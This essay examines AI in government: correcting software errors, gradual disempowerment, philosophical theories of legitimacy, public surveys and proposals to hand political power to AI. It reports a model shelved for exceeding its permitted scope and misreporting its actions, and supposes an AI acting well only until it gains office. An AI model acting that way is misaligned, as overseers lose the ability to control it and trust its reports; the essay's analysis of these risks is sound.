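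Competition between countries makes waiting riskier. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about replacing people with AI, but they expect states that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that give AI more power. This may well be true of air defence, where a few seconds matter. But competition is a poor reason to rush decisions about housing or pensions, because a foreign rival gains little if a city takes another month to divide its budget.

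### Correcting software

If a caseworker distrusts seasonal workers, retraining her may take months and may not work, and the office will have to retrain each of her colleagues too. Software seems easier to correct because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, developers can modify an AI system much faster than people can learn new skills.

In the invented office, the system's errors are easier to repair for the same reason they are unfair: they are concentrated in one group. If all 3,000 errors about seasonal workers come from misreading one kind of pay record, engineers might remove them with a single correction, and the system would then get only 1 per cent of cases wrong. The caseworkers' errors are scattered and have no common cause to remove.

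Someone has to notice the problem first, though, and an overall error rate of 4 per cent doesn't reveal it. One solution is to have caseworkers decide a random tenth of all cases without seeing the system's answers, and then compare the two sets of decisions. If each decision is yes or no, the caseworkers and the system would disagree in 59 per cent of seasonal workers' cases and only 7 per cent of everyone else's, a difference that would be hard to miss. Because caseworkers make more mistakes on average, this check would add about 200 errors a year.

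Noticing a problem is not enough if nobody in charge wants to fix it. An engineer may be able to change a program quickly, but that matters little if her employer profits from the error. Australian officials could have stopped Robodebt's averaging at any time, since the software worked as they had specified.

In learning systems, one kind of behaviour can get worse as another improves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release the next month. In tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its permitted tasks and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

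Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor in other ways, as it was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A government would face the same problem, because an AI persistent enough to help with a housing shortage might also start spending money the council had not approved.

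OpenAI found these faults in testing and cancelled a planned launch because of them, which supports the view that people can catch and correct bad software. By late November it had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*), so the faults may have affected only one version. But this means that a good record with one version is limited evidence about the next. A government that wants the benefit of frequent updates has to repeat its tests each time, which reduces the advantage in speed.

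### Taking the decision back

A parliament that lets software decide tax cases can pass a law to end the arrangement. People formally keep this power up to the fourth level of delegation, so supporters of AI can fairly say that the risk is limited. But it is unclear whether a government could still use the power after ten years of relying on the software.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, approach this question through principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal, such as a patient, gives an agent, such as a surgeon, a task that the principal can't fully supervise. The more an agent knows compared with its principal, the more useful it is, and the harder it is to control. Wuttke and colleagues identify three ways a government could lose control of an AI, even if the AI has no wishes of its own.

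- **Assessability** is whether people can understand and evaluate how the system reaches its decisions. A tax office can't do this if the manufacturer keeps the rules secret and the system only marks each return as correct or incorrect.
- **Dependency** is reliance on the system that makes the delegation hard to reverse. If the office dismisses its auditors, it may later find errors in self-employed people's tax returns and have nobody who can work out the cause.
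- **Contestability** may survive only on paper. An official still signs every tax bill, but without time to read it.

In the paper's example of poor contestability, the AI that makes a decision also carries out the first review of any objection to it, much as the invented benefits office reruns its own system. Taxpayers can get a human review only by going to court, which few can afford, so most errors go uncorrected.

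Wuttke and colleagues call the overall danger "failure by success". If a system works well for years, the auditors look like a waste of money, and the office loses the ability to replace the system just as it becomes completely dependent on it. A system that worked badly from the start would have critics, and the office would keep its auditors.

To see how the public might react, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three fictional descriptions of government at work, covering tax, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. People did the work in some descriptions, and an AI did it faster and more cheaply in others. Some of the AI descriptions also included one of the three problems. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control from 1 to 7.

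When the AI brought only benefits, average trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the sense of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points from 4.14. People apparently liked the faster service but still felt they had less say. Part of this increase may come from the wording, because one of the two statements used to measure lost control mentioned "anonymous forces", a phrase that describes a computer system well.

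Reading about any of the three problems had much stronger effects. The sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for work done by people. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted the state to use less AI. Participants had read about the same efficiency benefits, but these did not make up for losing the means to check, challenge or replace the system.

These descriptions were rather dramatic. The one on contestability ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and all three presented the problems as facts, so participants were judging systems that had already gone wrong. None of the descriptions combined AI with good safeguards, such as an independent appeal. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, as in many of these surveys. The experiment is good evidence that people care about keeping control, but it can't show how often governments would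 lose it.

A government that wants to keep the power to reverse course can pay for it in advance. Besides finding the system's errors, the caseworkers who decide a tenth of all cases in the invented office would keep their skills and could train others if the office had to switch the system off. Spending on them would look wasteful in every year that nothing went wrong, so a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut it.

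### If the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could go much further than one tax office. They argue that governments and markets serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because both need people. This need gives those in charge a reason to treat people decently even between elections.

A state needs citizens to pay taxes, so it benefits from educating them and letting them prosper. It also needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders they find immoral. Even dictators depend on guards who could turn against them. If AI did most of the work in the economy, most tax revenue would come from AI. If it also ran the police, the army and the administration, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue,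 which depend less on taxing their people and tend to give them less influence.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose influence over government without an AI rebelling or seeking power. Each step could be sensible by itself. For example, a ministry replaces some officials because software makes fewer mistakes, and its services improve. Crime and petty corruption may fall. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Anyone who wants to check these systems needs another AI to help understand them.

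People might notice and try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and countries or firms that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues admit nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this. They also think it would not be enough if each AI did what its designers intended, whereas some people who build AI believe fully aligned systems could safely be in charge.

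If human officials are part of what makes the state listen to citizens, making fewer mistakes is the wrong test. An AI could do better than every official it replaced and still leave citizens worse off. For example, a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an error rate for benefit decisions doesn't measure the loss of that check.

The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, but OpenAI's own figures show that people were still central even to AI research in late 2026. Norway's experience also weakens the comparison with oil. The country was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state has another source of income. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and officials, so it has not faced the more extreme situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

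Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as if it drove history by itself. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and organised refusal. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. A society that saw itself losing power would argue about it, and the conflict could slow the process, reverse it in some countries or send it in a direction nobody had predicted.

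Jedlička thinks that expectations alone can change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over may act on that belief long before it could. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to surpass human control.

Some of the evidence supports Jedlička. Australians who received false debt claims went to court, and the government had to give their money back. The British participants who read about the three problems turned against further use of AI, despite its benefits. Jedlička overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out, since they do discuss resistance, but they seem too sure that resistance would fail.

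His objection is stronger against the idea that disempowerment is inevitable than against the idea that it is a serious risk. Jedlička himself lists lock-in, where earlier choices make it very hard to change course, among the forces that will shape the future of AI. The Australians who won their money back also relied on human lawyers and judges, and on a government that accepted the result. Public resistance is most likely to work while such people are still in their jobs and know how to do them. If a system performs well for its first ten years, the public may have no reason to object until all the experienced auditors have retired.

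## If an AI governed better, would it have the right to govern?

Suppose an AI governed better than elected politicians and made fewer mistakes, even in unusual cases. Suppose also that nobody secretly controlled it and that the country kept enough experienced officials to replace it. Some people would say it should then govern. Others think citizens could still fairly object.

The dispute is about legitimacy, which can mean either that people accept a government or that the government has a right to rule them. Surveys measure acceptance, but a government that people accept may still have no right to rule. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the second meaning with the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's, which assumes that Caesar, unlike a robber, is entitled to the taxes he collects.

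### The case for rule by the wise

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship, in which the owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians and the navigator for the philosopher. The owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned how, and whoever is best at persuading or overpowering the owner takes the helm. They dismiss the one true navigator, who studies the stars and the winds, as a useless stargazer.

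Philosophers now use the word epistocracy for rule by those who know most, or for a system that gives them more political power. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists three claims behind it, which with their conclusion make this argument:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know more of these answers than others, or find them more reliably.
3. Greater knowledge or reliability justifies giving those people authority over the rest.
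4. Therefore, those who know best should rule.

Replacing "some people" with "an AI" turns this into an argument for algorithmic government. Anyone who supposes that the AI governs better has already accepted the first two premises, so the dispute is about the third. The first two are also hard to reject. Daniel Viehoff notes in *Authority and Expertise* that someone who denies that political expertise exists will struggle to explain why people criticise politicians or prefer one candidate to another.

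Jason Brennan gives the argument a modern form in *Against Democracy* (2016). A jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant, even if the jurors mean well. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant or biased voters choose a government, because everyone has to live under it. His remedies include extra votes for people who show that they understand politics. He has also defended a scheme in which everyone votes and takes a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed, and that estimate decides the election. This is close to algorithmic government, because a calculation could overrule the actual vote.

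### Why knowing better may not be enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund argues that expertise alone can't provide it.

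In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund discusses the proposal that economists should have more votes because they know best. He argues that if knowledge gave people the right to rule, and Catholicism were true, Catholics would have the right to rule even people who sincerely and reasonably doubted it. He thinks they clearly wouldn't have that right, and that the argument is no better for economists.

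He proposes instead that political power needs a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, do not qualify. But many mistaken views do, and a reasonable doubt is enough to defeat a claim to power. For instance, the most educated citizens were once mostly rich white men, whose position may have biased their moral judgment. A citizen today could reasonably suspect, without having to prove it, that education still goes along with some bias that nobody has noticed yet.

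Estlund still thinks competence matters. Few people would feel bound by laws chosen by coin toss, even though the method would be perfectly fair, since nobody would have more influence than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A guard may not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him partly because trials tend to reach the truth. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance. It has to be the most accurate method that all qualified points of view could accept, though not necessarily the most accurate of all.

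Brennan has a clever answer, which the economist Bryan Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan can argue that incompetent people should not have power over others, which leaves power with the competent. He doesn't have to claim that experts deserve it. This may work for voters, who all start with a vote that some of them could lose, but it helps an AI much less, because the AI has no vote to keep. Even if politicians are unfit to rule, someone still has to explain why an AI should replace them.

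Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a more promising objection in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, arguing that Estlund's test does not block every form of epistocracy. Reasonable people may never agree on who is wise in general, but they might agree on who is more reliable about one narrow question. An AI with a public record of accurate flood forecasts might pass Estlund's test. Unlike deferring to economists, deferring to an AI also doesn't rank some citizens above others. But Estlund's worry about hidden bias still applies, because people in particular companies choose the AI's data and training methods.

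Estlund's own theory may also support the case for AI rule. He argues that a person can be bound by an authority she never agreed to if it would be wrong for her to refuse it, as it would be with a decent jury system. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, a thesis on his work, argues that if this were right, people would be bound by whichever procedure solves moral problems best, democratic or not. If it is wrong to refuse a fairly good system, it seems worse to refuse a better one. Estlund can answer that only generally acceptable procedures count, but then the case against AI rule depends almost entirely on that test of acceptability.

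Some thoughtful people reject democracy, and if their view is qualified, democracy fails Estlund's test too. To deny that it is qualified, he has to explain why doubting the voters is less reasonable than doubting the experts.

### Raz's test

Joseph Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that an authority is legitimate for a person if she conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by working out those reasons herself. Someone gathering mushrooms, for example, has good reason not to poison herself. If she does better at this by obeying an expert than by trusting her own eyes, the expert has authority over her about mushrooms. She should then follow the expert's instruction instead of averaging it with her own guess, which would bring back some of her errors.

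Raz adds some conditions. The directives should reflect reasons that apply to the people who must follow them, not the private interests of whoever gives them. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which rules out an authority on whom to marry. People must also be able to find out that the authority meets the test, or they would be right to follow it only by luck.

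Unlike Estlund, Raz doesn't require a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, so his theory seems much more favorable to an AI that governs well. But Raz assesses authority separately for each person and each subject, so an AI that passes his test on one subject doesn't gain a general right to rule.

### One tax rule and two tests

In an imaginary country, self-employed people can deduct the costs of earning their living from their taxable income, and an AI now decides which costs count. A carpenter uses her van for both work and family trips, and she pays a childminder so that she can work.

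The van costs her €5,000 a year, and 60 per cent of its use is for work, so the right deduction is €3,000. She hasn't kept a log, and her honest guess is 80 per cent, which would give her €4,000. The AI has studied logs from thousands of vans and lets carpenters deduct 65 per cent, which would give her €3,250. If she follows the AI, her deduction will be €250 too high instead of €1,000 too high.

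On Raz's theory, this is a good reason for her to accept the AI's rule, because she already has a duty to pay her fair share and the rule helps her do so. The same reason doesn't apply to a plumber who records every trip, because he knows his exact figure and the AI's average would be less accurate. The AI might still have authority over him if the tax system works better when everyone uses one simple rule, but not because its figure for his van is better than his own.

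The van rule could also pass Estlund's test. Parliament has decided that people may deduct their working costs, and the AI only measures those costs. If independent auditors check the AI's figures against the logs and publish the results, it is hard to think of a reasonable moral or religious view that would reject the figures. The AI's power here depends on Parliament's decision, which elected members can change.

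Whether childcare should count as a working cost is a different kind of question. The carpenter says she couldn't work without it. A neighbour without children replies that having a family is a private choice and he shouldn't have to subsidise it. Another neighbour, who gave up her job to look after her son, points out that she would get nothing. The AI could predict how many parents would return to work under each rule, but all three might accept the prediction and still disagree about what is fair.

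Under Estlund's test, the AI would not be entitled to impose its answer on these people, even if the answer were correct. Each of them holds a reasonable view and could doubt that the AI understands fairness better than they do.

Raz's theory is less clear. If there is a correct answer and the AI is more likely to find it, his main condition favours the AI, however much people disagree. But the carpenter also has to be able to find out that the AI is more reliable. Auditors can count miles, but they can't measure how often an AI is right about fairness without first taking a side on what is fair. She might also think it more important for citizens to settle such a question together than to get the best answer. And if the AI's real task was to raise as much revenue as possible, its rules would serve the treasury instead of her reasons, and it would have no authority over her on either question.

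Raz's test compares how well the carpenter does by following the AI with how well she does by relying on herself. It doesn't compare the AI with parliament, so both could pass. A tax system needs one set of rules that nearly everyone follows, which gives her a reason to follow the rules already in force that does not apply to better rules on a laboratory computer. So even on the theory that suits it best, an AI would not gain the right to govern just by being better than the politicians.

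Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test is the wrong one for governments. It measures how well people do by obeying, so a ruler who gave nobody a say could pass. Defenders of Raz might reply that taking part in politics is valuable and that the test should take this value into account. But the more weight they give it, the less the theory supports rule by an AI.

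### An equal say

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases the case for democracy on equality. He argues that a just society treats its members' interests as equally important and lets them see that it does so. This is difficult because everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own side. Well-off people, for example, may sincerely believe that a tax that suits them is good for everybody. If they, or the experts they trust, decide alone, others have good reason to suspect that their own interests will come second. Giving everyone an equal vote publicly shows that nobody's judgment ranks above anyone else's.

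A supporter of AI could reply that an AI government would treat citizens more equally than any existing democracy does. Rich donors and well-connected firms now have far more influence than ordinary citizens. Under the AI, no citizen would have any influence, so none would have more than another.

The coin toss is equal in the same way, since no one has any influence over it. Christiano values having a say because it lets people correct decisions that overlook them, and an AI that left everyone without a say would remove this protection. The reply is stronger against actual governments than against his ideal. A woman whose interests politicians have ignored for thirty years might reasonably exchange a vote that has achieved nothing for a system that reliably took her interests into account. But she would have to be very sure that it would continue to do so, because she would have given up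 her means of objecting.

### Could everyone together be wiser than the AI?

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that including everyone tends to produce better decisions than relying on a few experts or a single system, mainly because it brings in more ways of thinking. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. The best individuals often think alike and get stuck at the same point, while someone in the varied group can see the next step. For example, a committee of tax lawyers might draft a rule on vans that is excellent except that it overlooks families who share one.

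Voting can add to this advantage. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are right more often than wrong, and make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any single voter. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will choose the worse option just as often. Real voters also watch the same news and repeat one another's errors, so their mistakes are not independent. Estlund thinks these problems defeat any attempt to defend democracy with Condorcet's theorem, which is one reason he claims only that democracy does better than chance.

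Neither result rules out a machine that does better. Hong and Page compared groups of problem solvers with each other, not with an AI trained on the writing of millions of people, which may include more points of view than any parliament does. Landemore's argument therefore can't show that a wiser AI would lack the right to rule. It does give people a reason to doubt that the AI is wiser, especially about problems nobody has written down yet. The two families with one van know about the gap in the rule before it appears in any dataset, and they are more likely to report it if somebody has to listen. An assembly could also use the AI, and so have both its knowledge and the families'.

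### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher and lawyer John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), adapts Estlund's argument to software. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He is not describing machines that seize power. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
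2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do both.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture, so any worker could learn where things were. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space and records the location. This is more efficient, but although the workers understand the general idea, they can't find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher fears that public decisions will gradually become like this, through a series of changes that each improve efficiency.

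If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know what it does, because the state can force them to pay. He doubts that better design can easily guarantee this. Companies and governments keep many systems secret, people often can't explain how learning systems reach their results, and each program interacts with many others that different teams have written.

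Danaher also considers the case for keeping these systems. He discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from prejudices that officials may unknowingly bring to discretionary decisions. Danaher warns that software can copy the same prejudices, but he accepts that careful designers may be able to reduce them. He therefore thinks dismantling these systems could lead to both worse results and less fair treatment. He looks at ways to keep people involved, starting with human review of the algorithms, but doubts that any would be enough alone.

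His first premise may be too demanding. Few people understand the human-written tax code, and nobody can see how a minister privately weighs competing interests. The opacity of the decision-maker also matters less if the decision itself is clear. Even if nobody knows how the AI arrived at 65 per cent for carpenters' vans, a carpenter can still read the rule, check it against her log and argue that the figure is too low. She is much worse off if the AI publishes no rule and just sends her a bill based on hundreds of patterns in her data. Danaher's objection is strong against such a bill but fairly weak against a published rule, because people could understand a law written by an AI without understanding how the AI arrived at it.

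### Choosing what to aim for

An AI that wrote clear laws would still need a goal, and Mireille Hildebrandt argued that choosing the goal is the job of politics. Plato's navigator couldn't choose the destination either, since knowing the stars doesn't tell him where the passengers want to go. According to König, Hildebrandt adds that people in a democracy keep reinterpreting the values it is meant to serve, by proposing rival interpretations, contesting decisions and reconsidering the rules.

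The childcare dispute illustrates this. If parliament tells the AI to let people deduct "the costs of working", the AI has to treat childcare as either a cost of working or a cost of having a family. People have changed their minds about this as more mothers have taken paid work, largely through argument. An AI that applied the older meaning perfectly would have kept the rule in place while society changed.

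Hildebrandt made this argument in 2016, and newer systems weaken part of it. A language model can discuss what a tax should achieve, set out several interpretations and revise its view after hearing objections. Developers could ask an AI to learn people's values instead of giving it a fixed goal. But they would still have to decide whose values it should learn, how to combine them, and whether to count what people want now or what they would want after more thought. Parents and their childless neighbours would give different answers, so developers would still face the political question when writing the AI's instructions. It is harder to object to an AI that helps citizens debate these questions and leaves the decision to them.

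### Do citizens reason this way?

Surveys can show whether ordinary people share the philosophers' concerns, though they can't establish whether an AI would have the right to govern. In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran the experiment on European Union decisions that König cites. They gave each of 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three descriptions of how the EU might set its annual budget. In one, politicians decided alone. In another, an AI decided alone. In the third, an AI made proposals and politicians passed them. Participants then rated the process on five-point scales.

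| What participants rated | AI alone, compared with politicians alone | AI proposals that politicians pass, compared with politicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input legitimacy) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput legitimacy) | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Reaching the budget's goals (output legitimacy) | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Agreement with the decision (output legitimacy) | −0.35 | No clear difference |

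An AI deciding alone scored lowest, even on citizens' influence, where the politicians had scored only 1.90 out of 5. People who felt they had little influence over Brussels apparently expected to have even less over an AI.

Participants did not accept that the AI would govern better. The description promised that it would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but they still thought it somewhat less likely than politicians to reach the budget's goals. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would reject a system they believed was better, so it doesn't clearly support Estlund.

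Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, studied a more practical decision about where to put wind turbines. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 Germans read that either an AI or a citizens' council would propose sites, and that a regional authority would have to approve them. The AI took account of how local people felt about turbines. Participants rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower with the AI than with the council, again out of 5, but they rated the two processes about equally on fairness, expected results and agreement with the decision.

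The gap in influence is unsurprising, because residents who sit on a council have more say than residents whose opinions appear in a dataset. Ordinary planning rarely includes such a council, so the gap might be smaller if the AI were compared with the usual procedure. More interestingly, participants noticed that residents had less say with the AI, but still considered the process about as fair. Christiano would presumably have expected them to mind more. However, officials made the final decision in both versions, so Lünich and colleagues did not test an AI that decided alone.

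They also tested whether a sense of emergency would make people more willing to use AI. Some participants read a statement by Robert Habeck, then the economics minister, describing energy as a weapon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The statement made no detectable difference to their ratings, although many of them probably already saw energy as a security matter.

The 2026 Global Dialogue comes closest to the philosophers' question, because the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Of those participants, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Like Estlund, these people seem to reject the idea that knowing better gives someone authority. Some may not have fully accepted the premise and may still have pictured a system that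 makes mistakes. About a third did not rule out an AI that makes the rules, although very few participants in the same survey wanted one to decide for their community.

At least 45 per cent of every demographic group the project measured supported the explanation that people should decide because "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not affected at all. This is an odd reason for keeping AI out of the courts, since a judge doesn't serve the sentence she passes and would have to withdraw from a case in which she had a personal stake. It makes better sense for lawmaking. A member of parliament who raises taxes has to pay them, and a voter who chooses badly has to live with the result, whereas an AI could get the childcare rule wrong for years without losing anything.

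## Why do some people who build AI favour handing it power?

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about whether AI should eventually hold political power. One detailed defence of the idea came from outside the AI companies, in the writer Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It discusses handoverism, the view that people should put human interests first, but that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests well. An aligned AI is one whose goals and conduct match what the people it serves intend and value.

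Alexander finds this view plausible, but he is in no hurry to act on it. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops very fast. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he promotes a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause in AI development.

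Critics sometimes confuse handoverism with successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity as ruler of the Earth, even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Alexander calls successionism very bad. The two views differ about whose interests count. A successionist could be satisfied if machines flourished and people died out, but a handoverist would consider that a complete failure. The early steps might still look much the same, because both would give AI more power.

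Some older statements from the industry fit neither view. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He hoped that people would merge with the machines instead of fading away. He has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them.

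### The state as a service provider

Alexander thinks that handing power to AI sounds wrong mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation and want one of their own to lead it. He prefers the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. He expects that cities would eventually use robots to collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently if robots could legislate better.

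The comparison works best for services whose quality people can agree on, such as bin collection. Legislators also have to decide what the state should aim for, including how much money to redistribute. People can also object to rule by AI without being nationalists, since Estlund's complaint that expertise doesn't make anyone the boss would apply equally to a human expert from the same country.

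Alexander sets out five proposals, from weakest to strongest, and even the three weakest would change government a great deal.

### An army that would refuse a tyrant's orders

The most limited proposal gives AI no public office. It starts from the fear, shared by Kulveit and colleagues, that if AI replaced workers and soldiers, a president with an obedient robot army could refuse to leave office. Leaders now depend on both groups, and most people in them believe in democracy.

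Alexander considers several ways to prevent this. The law could require the president, the speaker of the House of Representatives and the military chiefs to all approve every order, but then they could seize power together. In principle, a majority of voters could authorise each order with private digital keys, but he doubts any country would do this. He concludes that the military AI itself would have to believe in democracy and refuse to take part in a coup, as human soldiers might, which he calls "Kemalist AI".

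He adds that the defenders of freedom would have to stop every would-be dictator, because only one would have to succeed. For example, if the chance of a successful coup were 1 per cent a year, a democracy would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century.

The AI army has a similar weakness. If each yearly update had a 1 per cent chance of making it disloyal, its chance of staying loyal for a century would also be about 37 per cent. If the army refused all updates, a president couldn't retrain it to obey him, but a lawful government couldn't correct a dangerous fault either.

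Such an army would also need political judgment. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election and the courts disagreed, an army loyal to democracy would still have to decide whose orders to follow. Alexander's name for the proposal recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher shares the fear that a president with an automated army and civil service could escape every check, but proposes strengthening human oversight at the same pace as automation. Alexander would presumably reply that the overseers could conspire too. They could, but a larger and more varied group would find it harder, and citizens could replace the overseers.

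A government might also refuse to buy an army that could disobey it. In Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball describes a dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department. Anthropic's contract restricted the use of its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill people with no human involved. An official decided that the contract's restrictions were too onerous, but Anthropic wouldn't give up these two. The department cancelled the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms controlled by foreign states. The department could at least read these limits in the contract in advance, whereas limits that an AI applied by its own judgment would be harder to predict.

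### President Claude

A loyal army wouldn't stop voters from electing bad leaders, especially if candidates used AI to produce very effective propaganda. Alexander therefore suggests a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president. In his example, an imaginary Claude 10 runs in 2028 against JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It is cleverer than they are, can't lie and has no wants except to serve people. It asks for advice when it needs to, and its policies are closer to the voter's views than any rival's are. He asks whether the voter would still reject it.

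Alexander expects people to answer that such an AI must have a hidden flaw. He thinks this is too cynical, because machines already do some things, such as cutting a straight edge, more perfectly than people can.

The argument is strong if every part of the description is true. Claude 10 would also have a better claim to office than an AI that ruled only because it knew best, because the country would have changed its constitution to let it stand and voters would have chosen it. If voters could remove it four years later, they would arguably be giving up less power than they would to a permanent AI army, although Alexander ranks the presidency as the stronger proposal.

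But a real voter can't see whether the description is true. An AI that behaved well only until it took office would look the same during the campaign. Human candidates also deceive voters, but people have long experience of ambitious politicians and can rely on others, such as judges, to restrain them. Voters would also need to know who could alter Claude 10 after the election. OpenAI cut off the chatbot that Victor Miller had promised to follow if elected mayor of Cheyenne, and no company should have that power over a president.

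### An AI delegate for every citizen

Representatives can be corrupt or out of touch, but citizens who vote directly on laws often lack the time to study them. Alexander points to California, where interest groups put misleading proposals on the ballot. He imagines an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness, with a clause hidden at the bottom that gives $10 billion to the group behind it.

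His third proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", would give each citizen an AI delegate. Citizens could train their delegates by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a commentator they like and saying where they disagree. Each delegate would then vote as its citizen would if they were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates. Citizens could override their delegates and vote directly on any issue.

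This resembles the voting system that Suter and colleagues described, except that each person can instruct her delegate and overrule it, which addresses some of the objections to the earlier system. These powers also preserve more input legitimacy than a President Claude would, because decisions still start from what each citizen says she wants.

If an AI delegate votes as a person would "if she were cleverer", she can't easily check whether it has voted correctly. Suppose she opposes a new housing estate, and her delegate votes for it because it predicts that she would change her mind if she read the evidence. This serves her better than her own vote would have, unless the prediction is wrong, in which case the delegate has voted against her wishes. To find out, she would have to read the evidence, and she has a delegate because she has no time to do that. If parliament passes 300 laws a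 year and she checks three, her power to override the delegate protects her on only 1 per cent of them.

If most of the delegates ran on one company's model, they would share its biases, even though each seemed to belong to a different person.

### Which steps need aligned AI

Alexander's argument needs less proof at some steps than at others.

| Step | Does it assume that alignment is solved? | What people would have to verify |
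|---|---|---|
| Machines may provide the state's services | Not for simple services | That they provide them better |
| Rulers lose their checks when machines replace workers and soldiers | No, only that the machines obey whoever controls them | Nothing, since this is a warning |
| Military AI protects democracy | Yes | That it would refuse to join a real coup |
| An AI runs for president | Yes, and Alexander says so | That it will behave as well in office as in the campaign |
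| AI delegates vote for citizens | Yes, for every delegate | That each one follows its citizen's values |

The warning is therefore the hardest part of his argument to dispute. People can accept it without agreeing that an AI should guard democracy, let alone run the country.

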